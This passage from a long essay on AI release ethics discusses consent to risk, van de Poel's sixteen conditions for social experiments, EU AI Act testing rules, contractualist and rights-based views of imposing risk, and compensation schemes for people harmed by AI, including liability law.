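If people would have agreed to a risk, that may be evidence that the risk is acceptable, but it can't show that anyone gave permission. In medicine, for example, even if a reliable program predicted that a patient would later be glad of an operation, doctors would still need her agreement before performing it.

Unknown risks also make the thought experiment harder to carry out, because working out what people would say if they knew the risks requires knowing those risks. The alternative is to ask what people would accept without knowing, and sensible people differ about that. A young programmer with savings may be happy to take the chance, while a pensioner who would never recover from one large fraud may not.

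People could most plausibly consent to a procedure for handling the risks, rather than to the risks themselves. A patient lets a surgeon deal with unexpected findings during an operation, within limits. Members of a climbing club agree that the leader decides when to turn back. They know roughly how the leader will decide, even though they don't know what the weather will do.

The organisers of the school trial could tell parents that the tutor will teach only reading, that a university team will test the children twice a year and publish the results, and that the trial will end if the children fall a stated distance behind those in similar towns. They could add that any parent may withdraw a child without losing the school place. Parents could understand and agree to these terms before the trial starts, even though nobody knows what the tutor will do.

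Such an agreement still needs a limit on what the procedure may put at risk, because people who let a leader choose the route have not agreed to let her gamble with everybody's life. It also matters who can stop the trial. If the tutor's maker decides whether its own product has failed, the parents have mostly agreed to trust the maker. OpenAI's 2025 statement is close to this, since the company itself decides which risks are too great. The organisers would also have to ask again when the system changed substantially, because a parent who agreed to a reading tutor has not agreed to a replacement a year later that also talks to her child about friendships.

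Even a well-designed procedure doesn't get the consent of bystanders, such as the pupils in the next town, who never joined anything. A parliament could agree on their behalf, but the outvoted minority would not have consented in the medical sense, and neither would people abroad who had no vote. A decision can be legitimate without everyone's consent, and describing it that way is clearer than calling it consent.

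### Consent through representatives

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger tried to extend the idea of consent to whole groups. They treated engineering as a form of social experimentation because engineers cannot fully know beforehand what their products will do in use. They concluded that those who bear the risk should give informed consent, like the subjects of any other experiment.

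Van de Poel quotes two conditions that Martin and Schinzinger set for consent when the people exposed to a risk cannot be identified individually. The information a rational person would need must be widely available in an understandable form, and a group that represents many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk must consent on their behalf.

Consent through a representative works better for some technologies than for others. People who live near a planned chemical plant face similar dangers and could choose someone to speak for them. The people whom a general-purpose AI model may harm have much less in common. They may include the patients of a hospital that criminals will use it to attack next year and applicants to a firm that hasn't bought the model yet. Most of them won't know they belong to an affected group until the harm has happened.

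Van de Poel finds a problem with each condition. The information a rational person would need may not exist for an experimental technology. Martin and Schinzinger also don't make clear whether all the representatives must agree or only a majority. Van de Poel doubts that majority approval would still be a form of informed consent, but requiring everyone to agree may be too strict.

The worry about strictness comes from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that requiring individual consent gives everyone a veto. In medicine this is tolerable, because one patient's refusal doesn't stop the next patient from having the treatment. But many technological risks are collective. A nuclear power station exposes everybody nearby to the chance of a meltdown, so if each of them had to consent, one refusal would stop the project, however much the others stood to gain. With large groups,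 a refusal is almost certain. If each of 1,000 residents independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 23,000.

AI carries both individual and collective risks. Bad advice from a chatbot mostly harms the person who follows it, so if someone refuses that risk, the developer can respect their refusal by not giving them access. A model that helps criminals break into computer networks endangers people who have never used it. The developer could respect their refusal only by withholding the model, or at least that ability, from everyone.

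Hansson also thought that informed consent gives the public too small a role. A patient accepts or refuses a treatment that someone else has designed, but in his view people affected by an engineering project should help to develop the alternatives. He accepted that consent might still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. Applied to AI, his argument suggests that developers should keep asking users for consent but that bystanders need some other protection.

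### Sixteen conditions in place of consent

Van de Poel instead asked what purposes consent serves and looked for other ways to achieve them. He took the rules for research on human beings in the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule (part of US federal regulation) and matched them to four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy (people's right to make their own choices) and justice. He then adapted the rules into sixteen conditions for technologies for which nobody can list all the subjects or all the risks. The table gives these conditions in plain words.

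| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. |
| Avoid harm | 2. Somebody monitors the data and the risks, with care for people's privacy. |
| Avoid harm | 3. Those in charge can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to. |
| Avoid harm | 4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible. |
| Avoid harm | 5. They expand the experiment deliberately, so as to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. |
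| Avoid harm | 6. They keep it flexible, so that society does not become locked into the technology. |
| Avoid harm | 7. The experiment does not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises. |
| Do good | 8. It is reasonable to expect that society will benefit. |
| Do good | 9. It is clear who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment. |
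| Respect autonomy | 10. The people exposed receive information about it. |
| Respect autonomy | 11. Bodies with democratic legitimacy approve it. |
| Respect autonomy | 12. The people exposed can influence it, from its design to the decision to stop. |
| Respect autonomy | 13. The people exposed can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or gain particularly from it. |
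| Justice | 15. The possible harms and benefits fall fairly. |
| Justice | 16. Any harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, those harmed receive compensation. |

Conditions 10 to 13 serve most of the purposes that consent serves in medicine. People must still be informed, but a democratic body gives permission on their behalf. Which bodies have the standing to do so is a separate question. A majority could use this power to make a few people bear risks for everyone else's benefit, which van de Poel calls the tyranny of the majority. To guard against this, he requires that exposed people be able to influence the experiment and leave it. The conditions on justice also forbid the majority from leaving them with all the burdens and none of the benefits.

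When risks are unknown, a continuing say in a trial has an advantage over a signed consent form. A parent signing the form can consider only what she knows that day, but if she keeps a say in the trial, she can object in its second year to a harm that nobody had thought of in the first.

Withdrawal is a weaker substitute because people can't easily withdraw from a collective risk, such as van de Poel's example of a nuclear meltdown. He takes this condition from medicine almost unchanged. Although a parent can take her child out of the tutoring trial, nobody can withdraw from being a possible target of AI-assisted fraud. Where people can't leave, we have to rely more on approval and influence.

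Van de Poel also weakens some of the medical rules when he adapts them to technology. Under the Nuremberg Code, researchers should not run experiments that they have reason to expect will kill or disable someone. Van de Poel asks only that those in charge contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, because nobody can promise that a new technology will never cause a particular harm. Medical codes also require the benefits of an experiment to justify its risks. He asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, since people usually don't know enough about an experimental technology to weigh the two. Both changes are understandable, but they leave his list without a fixed limit on how much harm an experiment may risk, so whoever approves the experiment has to set one.

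He treats each condition as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, not as an item on a checklist, and he expects people to revise the conditions with experience. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher wonders how this would work in practice, and whether society may discard some conditions in the name of progress. He also doubts that anyone will apply the framework to digital products, where the market has largely decided what is legitimate. He notes that if Apple had been launching a revolutionary cancer drug in 2007 instead of the iPhone, people would have insisted on a decade of trials.

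Education is a more promising place to start, because researchers often know who their subjects are and already answer to ethics committees. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including Van de Poel, turn the sixteen conditions into procedures for such committees in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (2025). Researchers would start with small tests in controlled settings before moving to field experiments. The rules are stricter for software that does more by itself. Once a teacher hands over supervision to the software at times, this stepwise approach becomes compulsory, and researchers must ask users about problems as well as give them a way to report them. If early tests suggest that pupils are becoming dependent on the software, the ethics committee may have to pass the decision to a public committee.

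Dekker and colleagues keep individual informed consent as part of this process, so democratic approval doesn't have to replace it when the organisers can identify the people exposed. In the tutoring trial, the organisers could ask each parent for consent and also seek the town's approval.

A company can meet many of the first seven conditions by itself, as OpenAI's July episode suggests, but even the most careful company cannot give itself democratic approval.

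### Does it matter whether a release is an experiment?

The philosopher Martin Peterson disputes the idea behind these conditions, that new technologies should be seen as continuing social experiments. His *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticises three possible reasons for seeing them that way. In an earlier reply to Peterson, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel took the objection to be that his proposal merely replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an ethically acceptable social experiment. The new question might be easier to answer, according to *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press's summary of a chapter in Peterson's textbook.

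The new question may not be easier, because someone still has to decide which experiments are acceptable, and that seems to require the same judgements about harm, benefit and fairness. Calling a release an experiment also doesn't change what happens to people. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to starve herself, the harm is just as bad whether or not her parents think of the release as an experiment.

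One reply, suggested by van de Poel's framework, is to ask whether a technology is an acceptable experiment, instead of seeking a single verdict on it before people use it, when they know least about its effects. People would then look at how the technology is being introduced, for instance whether anyone is monitoring it and can stop it. They can answer these questions on the day of release, even if nobody can say how the technology will turn out. This is a good defence of the sixteen conditions, but it depends little on the word "experiment", since a regulator could require monitoring and a means of stopping without ever using that word.

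If Peterson is right that the label makes no moral difference, it is odd that existing rules depend so much on it. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, points out that scientists who interview people for research need approval from an ethics board, while journalists do not. Even within research, university and publicly funded studies usually have to meet ethical standards that do not apply when a company tests two versions of a product on millions of users, many of whom may not know about the test.

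Mollen finds no meaningful difference between kinds of research that would justify placing different ethical demands on them. He also warns that the different demands allow evasion, because universities, companies and public bodies often work together, and the partner with the fewest obligations can run the risky part. He proposes making the demands more consistent. It would be absurd to seek informed consent every time a company changed the colour of a button, so common rules would have to depend more on what is at stake for the people involved and less on who runs the test.

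### Where European law requires consent

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction between a test and a release. It exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Article 60 allows developers to run such tests on "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. The developer must first submit a plan to a national authority and register the test. The authority must approve the plan, but thirty days without a reply normally counts as approval, according to The Art of Service's compliance guide *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*.

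*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires developers to get people's free and informed consent before they take part in a test. Participants must receive clear information about the test's purpose, conditions and length, and about their rights. They may refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or being penalised (The Art of Service, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61*). The Act's preamble justifies such guarantees on the ground that testing may affect individuals (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 141*). The Act makes an exception for law-enforcement tests that would be impossible if the police had to ask first.

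The Act requires something fairly close to consent to a procedure. Subjects learn what the test is for, how long it will last and how to get out of it. A medical consent form would also describe the risks, but the Act mentions only "possible inconvenience". It also requires consent only from people who take part, and a pedestrian who walks past a robot during a test probably doesn't count as a participant.

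These rules are in force. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to extend Article 60 to AI in more kinds of regulated product, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in certain other products, including vehicles and machinery. Most of the same conditions apply to these tests, including consent. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

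The Act doesn't require consent for an ordinary release. Suppose a company has written software that ranks job applicants. If it tests the software on 200 applicants before launch, it must get consent from each of them, and any of them can withdraw. After launch, employers can use the software on 200,000 applicants without obtaining consent under the Act, though data-protection law may give those applicants other rights. The testing rule doesn't generally apply to ordinary chatbots, even before launch, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk.

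There is a reasonable argument for requiring consent in tests but not after sale. A system on sale should already have met the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, while nobody has yet established that a system being tested meets them, so there is less need to ask the users of a system on sale, or the people it judges, for consent. But the European Union's July amendments postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the company must get consent from its 200 test subjects, while the 200,000 later applicants have neither a right to refuse under the Act nor the protection of its high-risk requirements. If the company starts selling the software to private employers before that date, the requirements will apply to the software afterwards only if its design changes significantly.

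## When may a risk be imposed without consent, and what are the injured owed?

Most of the people a new AI system could harm will never be asked for their permission. If releasing the system is still justified, something other than their consent must justify it. Philosophers have suggested several possible justifications, which are easiest to compare using a single invented case.

Suppose a company releases an AI assistant to 100 million people. It saves each of them an hour or two of paperwork, which they would value at $20, but very occasionally its advice about medicines kills someone. Each user has a one in 10 million chance of dying this way. That is about the risk of driving eight miles in America, where roughly one person dies on the roads for every 80 million miles that people drive. About ten of the users will probably die, though nobody can say which ten, and the chance that everyone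 survives is about 1 in 22,000.

A cost-benefit analyst would approve the release. US agencies typically value each death prevented by a safety rule at about $13 million, so ten deaths count as a cost of $130 million, against benefits of $2 billion. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that such calculations ignore who gains and who loses. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to all Swedes outweigh the damage to health, but the people who live beside it bear all of that damage and get only a small share of the money.

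### Rights and the paralysis problem

One alternative starts from rights. Everyone has a right not to be killed, and in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing a slight risk of being killed also violates that right. Russian roulette suggests that it does. If a man spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, he has wronged her, even though she is unhurt and never finds out. Judith Thomson discussed such "pure" impositions of risk, in which no harm follows, in her essay "Imposing Risks". Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that a passer-by may use force to stop the man, and that no amount of enjoyment would justify what he did.

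But if imposing any risk violates a right, so does almost everything people do, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Smith's example is making toast, which carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. Releasing the AI assistant would violate 100 million rights, but so would opening a new bus route through a large enough city.

The obvious fix is a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Smith tries one in 500,000 for the sake of argument. The assistant's risk to each user is far below that, so none of its users would have a complaint, even though ten of them will die. Smith shows the problem with the example of a man disposing of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond, his one neighbour has a one in a thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, a million people downstream each have a one in a million chance. A threshold between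 those two figures would rule out the pond but allow the river, where the chance that somebody comes to harm is nearly two in three.

A threshold also permits some forms of Russian roulette. Suppose the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk to his neighbour falls to one in 600,000, but it is still wrong for him to pull the trigger. If he picked from about 1.7 million revolvers, the risk to his neighbour would be no greater than the risk to a user of the AI assistant.

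David McCarthy, another philosopher whom Smith discusses, accepts that every risk infringes a right but argues that good enough reasons can make an infringement permissible. This gives the right answer about the river, since a million infringements are worse than one. But rights seem rather weak if a wish for toast can override them. Sune Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers a version in which rights are not absolute but every infringement creates a duty to compensate. The release could then go ahead, but everyone whose right it infringed would be owed compensation.

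Playing low-risk Russian roulette on a neighbour still seems different from making toast. McCarthy, following Thomson, attributes the difference to intention, since only the roulette player means to endanger his neighbour. An AI company could appeal to this answer because it doesn't want anyone to die. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who is offered a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, yet he behaves about as badly as if he wanted to endanger his neighbour. A developer therefore needs a better defence than its lack of harmful intent.

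Smith proposes considering how normal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. In his wider work, an event is normal if it would need no special explanation. A loaded gun firing needs none, but if a toaster kills someone, something must have gone wrong with it. AI is hard to classify this way. Language models are widely known to sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so a death caused by false medical advice may be closer to the gunshot than to the toaster death, even if it is very unlikely.

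### Each person's prospects, or the people who die

Contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, counts an act as wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection normally wins, so the theory does not add up harms across people. For example, we may not kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs.

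Johann Frick argues in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) that people's objections to a risky act should be judged by their prospects beforehand, or ex ante. He imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they get one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick favours the second because it is the better bet for every child, although about a thousand children will probably die.

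The AI assistant passes this test. By the agencies' figure, a one in 10 million chance of death is valued at about $1.30, while each user saves time worth $20, so nobody has reason to reject a rule that allows the release.

The opposing, ex post view judges the release by what will happen to those who turn out to be harmed. Somebody will almost certainly die. That person can object that she loses her life so that others can do less paperwork, and no user has an equally strong objection to doing the paperwork, so on this view the release is wrong. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends the ex post view but admits that it looks far too strict, because it seems to rule out air travel on the grounds that parts sometimes fall off aeroplanes.

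Endörfer makes it less strict in two ways. The victims' objections count in full only if it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm. And if forbidding an activity would cost more lives than allowing it, the lives saved can justify allowing it, which is why ambulances may run red lights in an emergency but not to deliver medicine for a cold. He could accept the AI assistant if it also caught enough dangerous prescriptions to save 20 lives, but never just because it saved time.

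Under the requirement of near certainty, a pilot may be acceptable where the full release is not, although each user faces the same risk. With 100,000 users, the chance that the assistant kills anyone is only about 1 percent. A company could exploit this by treating its release as a thousand separate pilots of 100,000 people, and ten people would still die. Anyone who takes the ex post view therefore has to judge the planned release as a whole.

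The ex ante view also runs into trouble once people learn from the deaths. Suppose the first reports show that only people taking a certain heart drug are in danger, and that a million users take it. Each of them faces a one in 100,000 chance of death, valued at about $130 on the agencies' figure, which is much more than the assistant is worth to them. Everyone else is safe. The expected number of deaths hasn't changed, but under the ex ante view the company must now stop serving these people or fix the fault for them. That is the right thing to do, but it means that the original permission depended on not knowing who was in danger, and a company could keep that permission longer by not investigating.

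The philosopher Francis objects that the ex ante view gives too much priority to identified victims over statistical ones, but he also thinks the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. This seems sensible, although in the ten-deaths case somebody would still have to decide whether ten deaths outweigh 100 million small conveniences.

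### Fair systems and unchecked power

Hansson assesses a risk as part of a wider social system, rather than one release at a time. As *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) restates his rule, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He also wanted the system to be equitable. For example, you put me at risk when you drive to work and I put you at risk when I drive to the shops, but we are both better off than we would be without cars. People can also exchange different risks, so that I put up with the lorries that supply your factory and you put up with the chemical store behind mine.

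This would probably allow the AI assistant if its users are also the people it endangers. But the comparison with driving is imperfect, because drivers impose risks on one another, while users impose none on the company. The company alone decides how much to test the assistant and when to release it.

Maheshwari and Nyholm object to this kind of power. They draw on republican political theory, in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives him an order, because the master could give one at any time. Likewise, a company can dominate people by deciding what risks they run, even if nobody is harmed.

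Maheshwari and Nyholm's main example is the testing of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where some residents slashed the cars' tyres and threw stones at them in 2018. One couple's ten-year-old son had narrowly escaped being hit by one of the cars. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," the mother said of the company. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that companies had moved their testing to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules in states such as California, and that residents had no formal part in the decision.

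On this account, the residents would have had the same complaint if the cars had been perfectly safe but the company could have made them dangerous whenever it liked. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that people who play frisbee in a park also put strangers at risk without asking, but answer that the benefits of ordinary activities often outweigh the objection to imposing such risks. They would add to Hansson's rule the condition that the system of risk-taking must not involve domination.

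Their argument is more useful for deciding who should have a say than for deciding how much risk is too much. Ten million people could choose, through a well-run public process, to accept a foolish gamble without being dominated by anyone. The condition therefore must be combined with some limit on the harm itself.

### If bystanders bear the risk

In a variation of this case, the assistant never harms its 100 million users, but criminals use the model behind it to attack hospital networks. Each of 100 million people who don't use the assistant has a one in 10 million chance of dying because the attacks disrupt treatment. About ten people still die, and the users still get their $20.

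Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish people who make the decisions about an AI system, those who benefit from it and those exposed to its risks. One person may fill several of these roles. The users in the original case benefit although they don't decide, while the bystanders in the new case are only exposed to the risks. Douglas and colleagues argue that people who depend on someone else's decisions in this way are at risk of domination.

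Most people would probably think the second release much harder to defend. Few of the theories agree.

| Approach | Users bear the risk | Bystanders bear the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit sum | Allow | Allow |
| Right against every risk | Forbid | Forbid |
| Right against risks above a threshold | Allow | Allow |
| Ex ante contractualism | Allow, because everyone gains | Allow, although bystanders lose slightly |
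| Ex post contractualism | Forbid | Forbid |
| Hansson's rule | Allow if the wider system is fair | Forbid unless bystanders gain in some other way |
| Objection to domination | Applies if the company alone decides | Applies more strongly, because bystanders cannot leave |

The verdict clearly changes only under Hansson's rule. The ex ante result may be the most surprising, because the bystanders get nothing in return for the risk. But ex ante contractualists compare the strongest objection on each side, and a bystander's $1.30 worth of danger is less than a user's $20 worth of convenience. In an almost identical case from Endörfer, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of severe injury from falling debris. Ex ante contractualists allow the flights.

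Hansson's rule requires an advantage to each person exposed, so a gain to society isn't enough. A company could argue that bystanders benefit from AI indirectly, for instance through cheaper services or better medicines, and some surely do. But a retired farmer who has little to do with AI and whose hospital closes for a week has a strong case that the system doesn't work to his advantage.

### Can the lesson justify the deaths?

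Another possible benefit of iterative deployment is what the company learns. Suppose it learns from the ten deaths in the original case how to avoid 50 deaths from its next assistant. Someone might then argue that the release saves 40 lives overall.

This sum is misleading, because the company can also avoid the 50 deaths by not releasing the next assistant. People can't justify harming ten by saying they would otherwise have harmed 50. The lesson counts as saving lives only if the danger would arrive anyway, perhaps because competitors are about to release similar systems or because the next assistant will replace something even more dangerous. Even then, the company must have had no safer way to learn the same thing, which is the first of van de Poel's sixteen conditions.

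A further objection, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that nobody may use people merely as a means. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave two helpful examples in 1989. In one, doctors who are short of a treatment for a new disease give it to the patients who are easiest to cure, and the others die. In the other, the doctors leave the difficult cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. The same patients may die in both, but in the second the doctors are using them.

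A developer that releases a useful product, does its best to prevent failures and learns from those it couldn't prevent is more like the doctors in Quinn's first example. One that leaves a known fault in place to see what it does to people is like those in the second. Real companies can fall somewhere in between, and a simple test is whether the release would still be justified if the company learned nothing from it. If so, the lesson is an added benefit. If the release is justified only by what the company will learn from failures, the people who suffer them are test subjects, and the company should treat them that way, which includes asking for their consent.

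One problem for the ex ante view is that it can seem to allow almost any experiment as long as nobody knows who the victims will be. In one hypothetical case, doctors choose a few children by lottery and perform fatal experiments on them, and before the lottery this improves every child's chance of surviving a disease. Frick rejects this by requiring each stage of a policy to be justifiable to the people it affects at that stage. When the experiment begins, the doctors know which child they are about to kill, and her prospects are no longer good. His vaccine involves no such stage, and neither does an AI release until reports show which users are in danger. After that, continuing the release to collect more data would be very hard to defend to those users.

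### Payment before or after the harm

Whether or not a release was justified, it will leave some people worse off, and the theories disagree about what they are owed. Endörfer compares two ways of paying people who live under flight paths. The first pays $500,000, enough to compensate for the injury, to each person hit by debris. The second pays 50 cents to everyone under the flight path and nothing more to those who are hit. If each person has a one in a million chance of being hit, both payments have an expected value of 50 cents per person.

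For a farmer who has lost an arm, getting $500,000 after the accident is obviously very different from having been paid 50 cents before it. Yet someone who holds the ex ante view, and so judges only by people's prospects beforehand, has no reason to prefer the $500,000. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, someone who cared only about expected value would have to prefer the dollar. Endörfer calls it callous to tell the injured farmer that he has already had his money, and considers this a serious objection to the ex ante view.

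Defenders of that view could say that we also have a duty to help people in trouble. Endörfer answers that if this duty only requires driving the farmer to hospital, it isn't nearly enough. If it requires giving him the equivalent of $500,000, the ex post view can allow air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main attraction. They could also appeal to fear, or to people's dislike of gambling with their safety, but when the risk is so small, a slightly larger payment in advance would make up for either.

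The argument applies well to AI. A company might say that its users have already been compensated for their risk, because the assistant is free or costs less than it is worth to them. But that compensation comes before any injury, and it does not satisfy the claim of the family of a user who dies. The company can't make the same argument to bystanders, who bear the risk without using the assistant.

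On Endörfer's view, full compensation can make some risky activities acceptable, but not all. For example, it isn't acceptable to point a nearly full revolver at strangers' legs and fire, even if the shooter pays for the treatment. Nor can any payment compensate a dead person. Endörfer accepts that society perhaps shouldn't allow activities that will almost certainly kill and have only minor benefits. He also suggests that planes perhaps shouldn't fly over people's homes unless the airlines can compensate those they hurt. Few governments are likely to be that strict, but those that allow such risks need some way to pay the people who are harmed.

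It may be impossible to tell who the injured are. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 percent. That increase is visible in the statistics, but nobody can tell which patients would otherwise have been healthy. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent, which nobody could distinguish from chance in a group of 1,000. Ten deaths from bad AI advice about medicines could be just as hard to find. Among 100 million Americans, about 900,000 die every year, and some of them would have taken the wrong dose even without AI advice.

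### The American vaccine scheme

The United States already has a scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines, which benefit nearly everyone. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began taking claims in 1988. It was meant both to help injured people and to keep companies making vaccines.

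An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, files a petition in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington against the US health secretary, not the manufacturer. Government doctors review the medical records, and a judge known as a special master decides the claim unless the two sides settle. The petitioner doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine faulty. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within the stated time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner has to show that it probably did.

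The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents, so a vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It covers reasonable legal fees, even for many claims that fail. By 2025 it had paid out more than $5 billion and compensated about 12,000 people, or roughly one award for every million doses.

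The scheme fits Hansson's idea of a fair system fairly well. Almost everyone benefits from vaccination, everyone who is vaccinated pays a little, and the few who are injured receive help. It also covers one kind of bystander, a person who caught polio from someone who had taken the oral vaccine. In the ten-deaths case, the same tax of 75 cents a user would raise $75 million, or $7.5 million for each family.

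The limits on payments are much harder to defend. Congress set them in 1986, and inflation has since cut their value by about two thirds. The government values preventing a death at about $13 million when it writes safety rules, but pays $250,000 when a vaccine causes a death. The two figures measure different things, since the larger one reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, but the gap is still hard to explain to a family.

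People injured by newer products can be treated worse. The government put injury claims over Covid-19 vaccines into a separate emergency programme, with a one-year deadline, no right to take the claim to court and no payment for pain and suffering. By 2025 people had filed more than 10,000 claims and the programme had paid only a few dozen. Those claimants had taken the vaccines when experts knew least about the side effects, so they are the closer parallel to early users of an AI system.

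The scheme's method would also be harder to apply to AI. A list of injuries works because doctors know when a patient had a vaccine and what reactions it can cause. A chatbot company has records of what its system told a user, which may be better evidence than most vaccine claimants have. But the company will rarely have records of what happened to bystanders, and nobody can list the injuries caused by a system whose failures are still unknown.

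### Liability in America and Europe

A fund like this does little to make companies careful, because the tax is the same for a safe product and a dangerous one. The American law professor Gabriel Weil would use the courts to do that. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI should pay for the harm their systems do even if they were not careless. The prospect of a lawsuit won't deter a developer from risking a disaster too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so Weil would charge for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

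Suppose a weakness in a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so the expected cost is $100 million. If the same weakness is likely to cause ten ordinary injuries for which courts can award damages, each award should include an extra $10 million. Weil would give most weight to cases where the precautions that would have prevented the injury would also have made the disaster less likely. The developer then has a reason to take those precautions before a disaster happens.

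This would require a considerable change in the law. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. The extra money would normally go to the injured person, who would get far more than compensation for the injury requires, while everyone else who faced the larger danger would get nothing. That would be a strange way to compensate people, but Weil's purpose is deterrence.

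The model by Guerreiro and colleagues raises another difficulty, since a developer that believes its system is safe won't expect to pay damages. Weil would answer with his further proposal that developers be required to carry insurance. The insurer would have to make its own estimate of the danger, so an overconfident company would still pay a high premium.

Europe has chosen a more conventional approach. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. Anyone who suffers such harm can claim, including bystanders. Courts can order a company to disclose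 evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

A manufacturer can generally escape liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Developers argue for iterative deployment on similar grounds. If a court accepted this defence, the first victims would get nothing, even though their injuries taught the company what was wrong. Later victims would have a stronger claim, because the defect would by then be known and most AI companies can still update their systems. Member states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product, and there is a strong case for doing so for AI that companies release partly to discover its faults.

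### What a bystander would receive

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. The agent doubles a man's dose, which permanently damages his kidneys. He has never used the agent and doesn't know the clinic has one. His care and lost earnings come to $400,000, and a court would award him another $300,000 for pain and suffering.

| Scheme | What he would have to show | What he would receive | Who would pay |
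|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme today | Nothing he could show would help, because it covers only vaccines | Nothing | Nobody |
| The same rules extended to AI | That the agent caused the injury, or that the injury is on the list | $650,000, plus legal fees | Users, through a tax |
| Weil's proposal | That the agent caused the injury | $700,000, plus perhaps $10 million in punitive damages | The developer or its insurer |
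| EU directive | That the agent was defective and caused the injury | Up to $700,000, depending on national rules about pain and suffering, or nothing if the defect was undiscoverable | The manufacturer |

If the man had lost $700,000 to a fraudster who used AI to imitate his daughter's voice, he would do worse. The vaccine programme pays only for injury and death, and the EU directive does not cover purely financial losses. Weil's proposal might help, but he would have to find out which company's model the fraudster had used.

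The families of patients who die after an attack on a hospital may never learn that AI was involved, and a right to see a company's evidence doesn't help people who don't know which company to sue. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people injured by uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. AI developers could partly solve the problem by funding a similar body for victims who can show that an AI system harmed them but can't identify which one.

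None of these payments would fully answer Maheshwari and Nyholm, who argue that people can remain dominated even after they receive money, because someone else still decides what risks they run. Under liability, a company can no longer impose those risks with impunity, but it can still impose them at will unless the people exposed, or someone acting for them, can refuse.

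## Who could agree on the public's behalf, and has anyone asked?

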